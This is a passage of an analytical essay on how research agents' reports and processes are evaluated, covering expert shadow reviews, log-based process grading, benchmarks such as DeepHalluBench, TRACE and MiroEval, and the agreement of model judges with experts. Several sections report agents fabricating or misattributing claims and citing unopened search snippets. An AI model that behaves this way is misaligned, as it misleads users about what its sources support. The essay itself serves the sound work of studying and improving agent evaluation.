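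The AI reviews contained many of the experts' criticisms. On the TabPFN paper, the subagent objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not prove the general claim, which is almost exactly Nguyen's point. On the Personas paper, it criticized the use of hand-picked traits. But the AI reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, while the experts' objections called for new data or a new approach. This supports the view that experts are needed to identify the fatal flaw, although an agent that read its reviews more carefully might have found it without an expert.

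A test with only two papers, both rejected, can't show whether AI reviewers could replace the experts. A program that rejected every submission would have matched the experts' verdict both times. Testing whether a reviewer can tell good work from bad requires some good work, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their test had none. A simple extension would be to also give the AI reviewers the two original manuscripts, without revealing that people wrote them. The only informative errors are the Stanford tool's early recommendations, which show that at least one AI reviewer will pass a bad draft.

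The experts' scores have the same gap. The experts rejected both papers they saw, so their scores don't show what an agent would have to do to get a paper accepted by someone who has already answered the question another way.

### Fixed tasks scored by people

Each shadow evaluation question can be used only once. The Personas paper, for example, is now public, so a new agent could read it. To track progress over time, an organisation needs tasks it can reuse and graders who apply the same standard to each model.

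METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete when software can check the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated these measurements and added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of the added tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

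METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments, and they similarly trail experts on TASTE, a test of choosing between AI-safety proposals.

Ratings on the design task did improve, however. A year earlier METR had rated models "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless the bar is competent work rather than work a researcher would adopt. If so, the results show no success when judged by usefulness but a year of clear progress when judged against the bar. Newsroom America does not report how many designs or scorers there were, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

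METR's design task shares a strength with shadow evaluations, which is that the people scoring the proposals can judge usefulness in practical terms. They build evaluations for a living and could use a good one. But they also work for METR, and may prefer evaluations that resemble their own.

Open-ended tasks can be a small part of a larger assessment. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, the tests included Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. But METR relied mainly on background about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, such as an interview, a questionnaire and scores on 212 benchmarks.

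### Routine review: two people and 507 findings

In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) studied office staff checking an agent's work before using it, which is more common than close review by a specialist. Their centre at the University of Illinois Chicago has to document what becomes of the medical researchers it has funded. For each of ten researchers, an agent searched databases and the web, assembled a file of sourced findings and wrote a one-sentence summary of each practical benefit. Two staff members who normally do this reporting then separately marked all 507 findings as accept, edit or reject.

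Each reviewer took a median of 14 minutes per researcher. Arvan and colleagues compare this with an estimated 15 hours to assemble a record by hand. The time saving is probably large, but the study had no comparison group of staff assembling records by hand.

Both reviewers kept 414 of the findings (81.7%), counting those they edited. Both rejected 31, and they disagreed on the other 62. Raw agreement on whether to keep a finding was 88%, but kappa was only 0.43 because both reviewers kept the large majority of findings. On average, each reviewer rejected 62 findings, and the other reviewer kept half of those. With only one reviewer, many of the rejected findings would have been recorded.

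The reviewers disagreed more when the question called for judgement. They disagreed on 28 of 333 findings (8%) about researchers' online profiles, careers, grants and media coverage, and on 34 of 174 (20%) about clinical, community, economic and policy benefits. A reviewer can easily confirm a job title on a university page, but has to judge whether running a clinic counts as a benefit to the community or is simply a doctor's job. Of the 93 findings that at least one reviewer rejected, 33 had a weak source, 22 described something short of a real impact, and 16 credited the researcher with work in which they had played only a marginal part.

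The study measures what reviewers rejected, but it can't show what they missed, because nobody planted errors in the files. The reviewers were supposed to open the source of every finding before marking it. A typical file held about 45 findings, so 14 minutes allowed roughly 19 seconds for each. That is enough time to see that a profile page belongs to the right person, but hardly enough to read a paper and decide whether it changed medical practice.

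### Samples, loyalties and time

Kirgis and colleagues say that they could study only two papers because in-depth grading takes days of an expert's time. Before the experiment, the median forecast among their twelve collaborators was a 30% chance that the authors would give a paper at least a weak accept. If that forecast was right for each paper, the agents would still have failed on both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so the two failures are only weak evidence against it. The reviews are much more informative, because they show that neither paper came close and explain why. But they cover only two questions in machine learning and a model that Anthropic has since improved on.

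Kirgis and colleagues reply that the failures recurred in all five of their runs, including two earlier trials and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes an unlucky run an unlikely explanation. However, all five runs used the same two questions, and the outside authors graded only the two main papers. The team calls its evidence early, plans to test more papers, and recommends using shadow evaluations alongside automatic scoring and blind review.

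A harder problem is that an author may want the agent to have reproduced the author's own paper. Africa hinted at this in a side comment, which he marked as unsuitable for a formal review, writing that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper". The missing elements included an unsupervised search for traits and a link to another line of work, neither of which appears in the question the agent received. The reviewers had other loyalties, since they are coauthors of the study. One member of the study's core team also helped write the TabPFN paper. Some core team members are known, as the study discloses, for thinking that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon.

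Kirgis and colleagues answer that both papers were unambiguously poor, so a modest bias could not have changed the verdict. They published the reviews so that others could judge. For the original paper that is now public, they also released the agent's paper and detailed logs. The AI reviews also support this answer, although the team doesn't make that argument. The subagent had never seen the original papers and had no approach of its own to defend, yet it raised most of the same objections. Bias will be harder to rule out when an agent writes a paper that deserves a 3 or a 4. As one safeguard, scientists could write down what would count as an answer before they see any output.

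Kirgis and colleagues also had an advantage that other graders may not have, because their agents wrote badly. Africa called the prose "dense and heavily hedged", and the Personas paper had no plots of its results, so the presentation gave reviewers no false confidence in the method. As models learn to write better, graders will lose that warning sign even if the research does not improve.

In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes scoring eight reports by human teams at an AI safety hackathon. The organisers expected each report to take 20 to 30 minutes, including written feedback. Schipper suspected that good typesetting could raise a report's score for method by half a level, so he drew up questions that could each count towards only one score. His average mark for presentation still rose from 2.50 out of 5 for the first four reports to 3.25 for the last four. The later reports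 may have been clearer, and eight are too few to tell, but when Schipper reread the first four, he decided that he had been too harsh on two of them.

His remedies take little effort. He copied the scoring guide word for word, wrote one sentence to justify each score, and compared later reports with those sentences instead of with his memory. These steps help a judge stay consistent, but they don't give the judge more time to check sources. The snippet report is the best written of the three reports on the four-day week. If it cites about thirty sources, as the other two do, checking each for five minutes would take an expert two and a half hours, and the hackathon's schedule would have allowed half an hour at most.

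## Grading the research process instead of the report

The main argument for grading the process is that a good report is weak evidence of good research. An agent can guess correctly, or write a plausible sentence and attach a link afterwards, and the text will look the same as if the agent had done the work. Supporters of process checks therefore ask whether the steps before each claim justify it. These checks can also be fast. A program can search the log of the snippet run in a second and find that the agent never opened the furniture study.

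Careless successes are common on questions with known answers, where researchers can identify them. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs on such questions. Language models proposed possible errors in each run, and seven experts, who spent over 300 hours each, decided which ones had affected the route to the answer. Of the runs that reached the right answer, 36.9% contained at least one such error. The "Lucky Passes" that Sahoo and colleagues found are the equivalent in programming. Open-ended questions have no answer key to show which careless runs produced a bad answer.

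### From a raw log to claims a grader can check

A raw log mixes queries, page text, failed calls, retries and messages between subagents. To make it readable, Wang and colleagues first attach each tool's result to the call that produced it. They then cut the log into spans, starting a new one when the agent changes what it is looking for, the time period it covers, the candidates it is considering or the test it applies to them. If the agent only rewords a query or retries a page, the span continues. Each span gets one of eight labels: planning, retrieval, source verification, extraction, computation, decision-making, recovery or finalization. Logs in TELBench, the test set they built from these runs, average about 12 spans.

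Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, divide runs much more finely, into single actions and single claims. The runs they checked by hand had about 155 actions and 286 claims each. Small units are easier to verify, but splitting can change what a claim means. If the splitting model separates "output rose 8%" from "per hour", the checker will approve a claim that differs from the one in the source. Zhan and colleagues therefore instruct the model to keep conditions and qualifiers attached.

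The next step is to link claims to evidence. Wang and colleagues keep a ledger that records where each claim first appears, where the agent first relies on it, and which later spans reuse it. For example, a company's name in a search query is only a guess, but it becomes a commitment once the agent reasons from it. A model then grades the support for each commitment as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. "Weak" includes claims that rest on a search snippet. Finally, the method traces how the agent used each poorly supported claim, and marks an error only if the agent built on the claim or put it in the answer. Failed searches, tentative ideas and mistakes that the agent later corrected do not count as errors.

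The order of events matters too, since a page the agent opened after settling on a claim can't have been its reason for the claim. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, handle this with an "evidence bank". After every step, the software stores the tool used, the input and the result, and the judge compares each new thought only with what was already in the bank. A thought the bank doesn't support counts as ungrounded, even if it is true and the model knew it from training. Zhan and colleagues instead accept common knowledge and reasonable inferences. Their rule suits research better, because facts like the number of days in a week don't need a source, but it leaves more to the judge's discretion.

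Organizing the log this way helps some judges more than others. Kim and colleagues planted ungrounded thoughts in otherwise correct runs and tested five models as judges. With the evidence bank, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in classifying thoughts rose from 89% to 96%, while o3-mini's stayed at 95%. The tasks were short jobs using software tools, so the benefit could be larger on a long research log, where a judge has more to track.

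### The three runs, claim by claim

Here is how the support grades apply to the main claim of each report on the four-day week:

| Run | Main claim | What is in the log | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | Office-based firms mostly maintained weekly output | The agent opened the evaluations and compared how firms measured output | Direct | Pass |
| Shift-work | Weekly output falls where people must staff a machine or telephone line | The agent opened production records and compared them with the 25% gain in hourly output that firms would need | Direct | Pass |
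| Snippet | Weekly output rises by 8% | One search result, with the page unopened | Weak | Fail |

The two sound runs pass by different routes, and the grader doesn't need an answer key or have to judge which route was better. The snippet run fails because the agent included a weakly supported claim in its conclusion.

A pass means only that the agent did the research to support its claims. An agent could read three minor studies carefully, report them faithfully and never find the large study that contradicts them. Its log would look sound to anyone who didn't already know about the large study.

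### DeepHalluBench: errors from planning to report

DeepHalluBench is Zhan and colleagues' benchmark for auditing a whole run. The commercial agents they tested don't provide structured logs, so the team rebuilt the runs from what each product's web page displays.

To check a claim in the final report, the software finds the five most relevant 15-sentence passages in the cited documents and checks whether any of them supports the claim. A small model handles the easy cases and a larger one handles the rest. If no cited passage supports the claim, the software searches everything else the agent retrieved. Zhan and colleagues call the claim a misattribution if another retrieved source supports it and a fabrication if none does. A claim can therefore count as a fabrication even if its source is real. The snippet report's 8%, for example, comes from a real page but would be a fabrication if nothing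 the agent retrieved supported a weekly rise.

The audit also covers planning. It breaks the user's question into separate conditions and counts those that no action addressed. It also counts actions that depart from the question and actions that look reasonable but build on an earlier false claim. Another score, from 0 to 1, measures how much relevant material the agent retrieved but did not use.

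| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Conditions neglected | Unused material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 0.39 |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.24 |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible | 0.48 |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 0.10 |

Four of the six agents fabricate or misattribute 22% to 23% of their claims, but they need different fixes. OpenAI's agent more often makes claims that nothing it retrieved supports, while Perplexity's more often retrieves the evidence but cites the wrong page. A single accuracy score would not show this difference.

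These rates don't describe ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on a large pool of questions, kept the 75 that produced the most errors, and added 25 questions altered to have no answer.

They also describe a "domino effect", in which early errors lead to later ones. In Gemini's and OpenAI's runs, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. But only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on a false claim. Many of the other links join two false claims when one logically implies the other, which can also happen when an agent repeats itself. The evidence is therefore better for repetition than for early errors causing later ones.

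The validation is more thorough than usual. The claim checker was right on 95.2% of cases in FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, and 87.3% in SciFact-Open, a scientific one. Two annotators also reviewed 20 full runs, about 8,800 actions and claims, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83. When they compared the software's output with their own labels, they found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed. After the team revised its prompts, the share fell to 46% and then to about 4%. But the team tuned the prompts on the same 20 runs, so the error rate on new runs is probably above 4%.

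### TRACE: one score for answer and process

*TRACE* combines the answer and the process in a single number, which it calls utility:

U = A × √(E × C)

A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. E is the efficiency of the run, and C is its "cognitive quality". Because E and C are multiplied, a high value for one can't fully make up for a very low value for the other.

Cognitive quality is the average of two measures, evidence grounding and robustness. Evidence grounding starts with the probability that the cited evidence supports each claim in the answer. It takes the geometric mean of these probabilities so that one unsupported claim lowers the score sharply. With three claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.73 but the geometric mean is 0.46. Robustness measures how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information that the benchmark's designers planted.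 Recovery in one step scores 0.90, and recovery in five steps scores 0.61.

Efficiency depends on the number of steps T and their total cost K:

E = (1 + 0.05 ln T) / (1 + ln K)

K includes an extra penalty when two steps in a row bring the agent no closer to the correct answer, measured by the similarity between the retrieved text and that answer.

The paper opens with two illustrative runs. One seems competent to a grader who looks only at results, but its utility is 0.35. The other, with systematic planning and evidence for its claims, gets 0.88. A correct run could score 0.35 with, for example, an efficiency of 0.7 and a cognitive quality of 0.175 (√(0.7 × 0.175) = 0.35).

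The ranking of agents on 500 test questions also changed. Among the leading open-source agents, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the most questions correctly (65.8%) but had a utility of only 0.65. AgentFounder-30B answered 60.1% correctly and had a utility of 0.81.

The published utilities don't fit the formula. A wrong answer scores zero, so an agent that is right 60.1% of the time shouldn't average 0.81 when its efficiency and quality scores are both below 1. Most likely, the published figures average only the successful runs. If so, multiplying each by the agent's pass rate accounts for the failures and gives 0.49 for both AgentFounder and WebSailor-V2, 0.44 for ReSum and 0.43 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek still drops from first place to fourth, but AgentFounder no longer leads alone.

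*TRACE* also can't grade the four-day week reports, because it needs the correct answer both to score the result and to judge whether each step made progress. A further test also requires a reference trajectory, because it measures how much of a model solution an agent must see before it succeeds. The paper doesn't compare its scores with human judgments of the same runs, so the case for its weights rests on the reasoning behind them.

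### MiroEval: does the report match the research?

*MiroEval* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) grades the research process without a known answer. The benchmark comes from MiroMind, a company that builds research agents. It has 100 tasks, 30 of which include attachments such as images or spreadsheets, and the team tested 13 systems in March 2026.

A model first reduces each log to a list of steps and key findings, and GPT-5.2 then scores the process. Half the score covers how the agent did the research: breadth of search, depth of analysis, refinement of early conclusions, critical thinking about sources, and efficiency. The other half covers whether the main findings in the log appear in the report, whether the report's conclusions trace back to the log, and whether the agent dealt with conflicts between sources.

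On the 70 text-only tasks, systems scored 60 to 87 out of 100 for carrying their findings into the report, but only 37 to 63 for conclusions that can be traced back to the log. Agents mostly report what they find, but they also add material that isn't in the log. They may have invented it, known it already, or reached it through reasoning that wasn't logged. Comparing companies' systems is therefore difficult, because a system that shows more of its work can score higher without researching any better. MiroMind's own agents came first, third and fourth on process.

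One case study shows what grading the process can add. The task was to identify the companies that hired the most graduates of China's leading universities from 2023 to 2025. MiroMind's top agent, MiroThinker-H1, limited its count to companies early on and found that many universities' figures combined companies with public bodies. It concluded that the evidence supported a list of candidates but not a top ten. Another MiroMind agent retrieved more local records, but its conclusions went beyond what they showed. A grader who saw only the reports might well prefer a confident top ten.

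The evidence that people agree with these scores is thin. Five volunteers ranked ten systems on five tasks, and their ranking closely matched *MiroEval*'s (Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings, was 0.91). But they saw both the log and the report and ranked overall quality, so their agreement could come entirely from the reports. The choice of judge also affects process scores, as it does rubric scores. Replacing GPT with Gemini raised process scores by 17 to 21 points, although the overall order of the six retested systems stayed the same.

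### Do process criteria bring back a preferred path?

A criterion such as efficiency or orderly planning can reward one way of working, just as a reference trajectory does. Suppose the shift-work agent started with press releases from firms trying the four-day week, realized that those firms had volunteered, and turned to production records instead. The press releases contributed nothing to the final report, but reading them led the agent to a better approach.

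Several methods would count that reading as waste. Kim and colleagues define efficiency as the share of the collected evidence that is strictly necessary to deduce the answer. A second source that confirms the first is unnecessary by this definition, so an agent loses marks for double-checking. In *TRACE*, two steps in a row that only rule out wrong answers incur an extra penalty, because they bring the retrieved text no closer to the right answer. Length alone also lowers the score. If every step counts as 1 and there are no extra penalties, a 10-step run has an efficiency of 0.34 and a 30-step run 0.27, even if all 30 steps were useful.

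DeepHalluBench's score for unused material has a similar problem. A group of passages counts as used only if it supports one of the agent's claims, so an agent that reads a relevant page and rightly rejects it as unreliable may appear to have overlooked it. Salesforce's agent has the best score, 0.10, and Zhan and colleagues think this is likely because it retrieves less.

The programming study by Sahoo and colleagues goes furthest in this direction. In the score that defines a Lucky Pass, 65% of the weight measures resemblance to earlier successful runs, and another 25% rewards moving steadily from exploring to editing to testing and penalizes going back. Some of their Lucky Passes may therefore be unusual but sound solutions.

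Even an exact measure of detours doesn't show that an agent searched badly. *DetourBench* (2026) uses tasks small enough for software to compute the shortest possible route, but it doesn't call any extra step unreasonable, because that route assumes knowledge the agent didn't have. In one experiment, four models worked on 40 problems with and without a sentence naming the view of the records they needed. Without it, the models read about four irrelevant provisions per run instead of one, and their success rate fell by 41 percentage points. The models were equally capable in both conditions, so the extra reading reflected the missing information.

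Users pay for every step, and an agent that repeats the same failed query wastes their money, so there is good reason to report cost. But cost should be kept separate from soundness, because a combined score lets efficiency make up for lower quality. Under *TRACE*'s formula, a correct run with a quality of 0.9 and an efficiency of 0.4 scores 0.6, and so does a correct run with a quality of 0.45 and an efficiency of 0.8. *DetourBench* avoids this problem by reporting success and detours separately.

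One way to separate the two kinds of criterion is to ask whether a careful researcher could violate the criterion and still justify the conclusion. Nobody can justify a claim about a page's contents without having seen them, so that requirement applies to any inquiry. But a researcher can take a long route or change plans halfway and still justify the conclusion. How broadly a researcher needs to search depends on the claim. One firm's records are enough for a conclusion about that firm, but not for one about firms in general.

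| Method | Required of any sound inquiry | Matters of style or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Support for every claim the answer depends on | None |
| Zhan and colleagues | Supported claims, attention to the user's conditions, no building on false claims | Using most of the relevant material retrieved |
| Kim and colleagues | Thoughts grounded in earlier evidence | Little unused evidence |
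| *TRACE* | Claims supported by the cited evidence | Few steps, quick recovery from false leads |
| *MiroEval* | Conclusions that trace back to the log, conflicts between sources resolved | Efficiency, and breadth or depth beyond what the claims need |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Testing the solution | Resemblance to earlier runs, no backtracking |

The objection therefore holds for parts of most of these methods, but not for process checks in general. Wang and colleagues' rules show that a grader can ignore style altogether.

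*MiroEval*'s published scores also allow a rough test of which process criteria are more closely related to report quality. *MiroEval* reports a correlation of 0.88 between process scores and the quality and accuracy of the reports. A recalculation from the text-only scores of the 13 systems gives a correlation of about 0.81 for whether conclusions trace back to the log, but only 0.21 for efficiency. Without the top-ranked system, the correlation for efficiency is close to zero. The sample is small, and some link with traceability is expected because claims that an agent never researched are more likely to be wrong. But there is no evidence in these scores that agents with more efficient runs write better reports.

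## Do model judges agree with experts?

Rubrics and most process checks rely on a model's verdicts, so their scores can be no better than the model's judgement. Supporters of model judges cite how often these verdicts match human ones. In Du and colleagues' benchmark, the judge agreed with the experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. Critics reply that agreement on average scores can hide many errors on individual reports. Some also doubt that a person's preference between two long reports is a good standard.

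The published figures can be interpreted either way. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from a dozen benchmarks. On ResearchQA, the judge agreed with experts on 75% of pairs, and the experts agreed with one another on 84%. On OpenScholar, the figures were 50% and 68%.

### Right about systems, wrong about reports

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 questions, and an expert and a model judge each pick the better report for every question.

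| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prefers A | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Expert prefers B | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose a model judge and an expert each compare reports from systems A and B on 100 questions. Both prefer A's report on 60 questions, so both rank A above B by the same margin. But they pick the same report on only 52 questions (A's on 36 and B's on 16), which is what chance would give (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), so kappa is 0. Measured against the expert's choices, the judge gets the ranking right but 48 of the 100 pairs wrong. This could happen if the judge's choices depended on A's house style and not on what the reports said.

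Random errors have the same effect, but milder. Suppose A's reports really are 5 points better out of 100, and the judge's marks for single reports have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. On one pair of reports, the judge will give A the higher mark only 57% of the time. Over 100 pairs the errors mostly cancel, and A gets the higher average mark 96% of the time. This judge is accurate enough for a developer choosing between two systems, but not for a reader deciding whether to trust one particular report.

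Asking more questions reduces random errors, but it doesn't reduce a judge's bias toward A's style. A judge with that bias could still rank A first after B had become better.

### What the experts were asked

Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested the institute's own benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, which uses real users' questions about computer science. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each report on four measures and averages the scores. Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers, and answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

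Five experts, most with doctorates, each read three reports on the same question and ranked them, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. The experts covered 200 questions and six systems, and two of them ranked every set.

The correlation between the judge's rankings and the experts' (Kendall's τ) was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports. On pairs where the experts agreed with each other, the figures rose to 0.60 and 0.36. The judge ranked systems better than single reports, as the example above would suggest, but still not especially well. Much of the disagreement came from one system, Elicit, whose reports the experts liked less than the judge did, possibly because the team had reformatted them. Without Elicit, the system-level figure was 0.70, or 1.00 on the pairs where experts agreed. These higher figures deserve some caution, since dropping the worst-fitting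 system usually raises a correlation, and five systems make only ten pairs.

Agreement also depends on which systems are in the test. When the team kept only a strong, a middling and a weak system, the experts agreed much more with one another and with the judge. Including a bad system can therefore raise a benchmark's agreement figure, so figures from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

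The experts agreed with one another on 55.0% of pairs, counting it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. According to the paper, giving those cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%. But half credit could add at most 22.5 points, so the higher figure was probably calculated with full credit. If so, the experts chose opposite winners on only about 17% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were about whether either report was better.

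A ranking doesn't show why an expert liked a report, so Hwang and colleagues also had experts rate each report on the benchmark's four measures. These were either "near-experts", who worked on benchmark questions in or close to their fields, or "deep experts", who wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately. The table gives the share of pairs on which each of the judge's measures agreed with the experts.

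| Judge's measure | Near-experts: overall preference | Near-experts: same measure | Deep experts: overall preference | Deep experts: same measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25% | 58% | 25% | 60% |
| Answer relevance | 32% | 43% | 23% | 55% |
| Citation precision | 53% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Citation recall | 43% | 63% | 49% | 53% |
| All four combined | 65% | 67% | 57% | 59% |

The answer-recall measure looks worthless when compared with the experts' overall preferences, but it does more than twice as well when compared with their ratings of coverage. The judge measured coverage tolerably, but the experts weren't choosing their favourite report by coverage. Hwang and colleagues conclude that preferences between pairs are suitable for ranking systems, and that claims about a particular measure need human labels for that measure. The result for citation precision hardly changed,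 partly because the experts and the judge had checked different claims. In a follow-up where they checked the same claims, agreement reached 75% for citation precision and 69% for citation recall, and the judge was usually more lenient than the experts.

The paper also concludes that a model judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert, but the evidence is slight. Agreement with the judge was 65% for the near-experts, who judged 60 pairs, and 57% for the deep experts, who judged 75, a gap that chance could produce. The two groups also had different questions and slightly different systems, and the deep experts agreed with the judge more on answer relevance. The conclusion is still plausible, and it fits the shadow evaluations, where the specialists knew which criticisms were fatal.

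In a smaller follow-up, the experts reviewed passages where they and the judge had disagreed about relevance, this time with the judge's reasons available. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their original answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise, near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, and deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. This supports the view that many apparent errors are matters of opinion. But people can also abandon a correct answer after reading a fluent explanation, and those who know the subject less well are probably easier to persuade.

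Changing the judge made little difference to agreement with the experts' preferences, which stayed between 51.5% and 57.1% across six judge configurations from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But on *DRACO*, changing the judge moved one system's score by 25 points. Judges can evidently differ a lot in how harshly they score and still rank reports similarly. The judges' overall scores on ScholarQA-CS2 also correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, so a panel of several models may repeat many of the same mistakes.

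### Comparing reports and scoring them alone

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can pick the best of two, three or four reports on the same question. It has 331 such sets, and the reports in each set differ in length by at most 10%, so a judge can't succeed by picking the longest. Besides general language models, the paper tests reward models, which other developers trained to give a text a single score.

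| Judge | Best of two | Best of three | Best of four | Full order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 91% | 81% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81% | 85% | 79% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 60% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 66% | 70% | 73% | 48% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% | 4% |

The Llama model was the best reward model overall. GPT-4.1 did best on pairs of reports but fell far behind when it had to handle three at once. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

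These language models saw the competing reports side by side. When they instead scored each report alone, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points on pairs and 28 on sets of four. Qwen3 dropped from 81% to 52.5% on pairs. The models gave most reports a score of 80 or 85, and equal scores don't show which report is better.

The benchmark counts a tie as a wrong answer, so 52.5% doesn't mean that Qwen3 was guessing. A judge that tied on 35 of 100 pairs and chose correctly on 52 of the other 65 would score 52%, despite being right 80% of the time when it picked a winner. Ties are still a problem for anyone who needs a ranking. Direct comparison avoids them, but shuffling the reports changed accuracy by up to 7 points, and the judge has to pick a winner even when both reports are bad.

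The correct answers in this benchmark also came from models. Liu and colleagues took them from two existing rubric-based graders, one of which was Du and colleagues' method with Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who had doctorates or were studying for them then removed the sets where they completely disagreed with the model. So the benchmark mainly measures how well a judge without the rubric can reproduce the verdicts of a judge that has it.

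The team examined 52 cases that at least two of three judges had got wrong. In 33 of them (63.5%), the judges had relied on qualities that the rubric didn't reward. In one of these, the judges compared two reports on how to improve small language models. The first explained why distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, works better than reinforcement learning. The second presented the evidence for reinforcement learning. The rubric gave the most weight to explaining why distillation works better, so the first report scored 0.56 and the second 0.33, but all three judges preferred the second. A specialist who favors reinforcement learning might have agreed with them.

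Other errors are harder to excuse. Judges marked true facts as invented because the facts were unfamiliar, overlooked missing or fictional references, and treated length and tidy formatting as signs of depth. Each of these errors occurred in four cases. Liu and colleagues found that dense tables and precise numbers often misled judges about sourcing. The "8%" in the snippet report could mislead a judge in the same way.

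### How much the rubric gives away

Giving a judge the rubric doesn't guarantee that its verdict depends on the report, though it should keep the judge to the relevant criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the wording of each criterion, without seeing the answer under review. The classifier did better than chance on both HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and Sharma and colleagues' ResearchRubrics. Some of its scores exceeded 0.8, where guessing would give about 0.5.

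Verdicts can be predictable without being biased, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Anyone would guess, for example, that more reports mention the four-day week than give the exact change in output at a particular firm. But predictability casts doubt on the usual way of testing judges, which pools the verdicts on all criteria. Suppose a rubric has equal numbers of easy criteria, each met by 90% of reports, and hard criteria, each met by 10%. A judge that marked every easy criterion as met and every hard one as not met, without reading any reports, would agree with a human 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. A fairer test would check, for each criterion separately, whether the judge can tell the reports that meet it from those that don't.

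Bagaria and colleagues tested whether a model judge's verdicts change when the answer or the criterion does. For each of 493 HealthBench criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge's verdicts changed as they should have in only 37.7% of the pairs. When the team kept the answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criteria, verdicts flipped for 32.2% of one model's answers and 16.8% of another's.

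These numbers are alarming, but they come from a single weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model released in 2024. The paper claims that limited capacity doesn't explain the result, but establishing that would require testing a stronger judge. Another small model wrote the opposing answers, and despite a manual check, some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. All the reversals also involved medical conversations, not research reports. The result is a good reason to run the same inexpensive test on the judges that benchmarks use, but it is not evidence that those judges ignore the text they grade.

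### TASTE and the limits of expert preference

Judging research proposals is harder than judging reports because the results don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI-safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each prompt, four of them scored the proposals, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The team checked each researcher's preference against the scores of the other pair, who had not been in that researcher's discussion.

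The two pairs of researchers barely agreed, preferring the same proposal 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues kept only those preferences, and only where the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that a researcher would match the label on these 77% of the time.

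Recordings of the discussions help to explain the low agreement. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which is easy to correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Researchers can disagree for either of these last two reasons even when they understand the proposal.

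The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the other 18 all scored within the range of chance. Guessing could also explain the 60%, since the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would score about 60% on average. However, there are signs that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Given its overall score of 60%, it must have got only about 4 of the remaining 18 pairs right, far below chance. In those pairs, both proposals answered the same prompt, and models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the prompt raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

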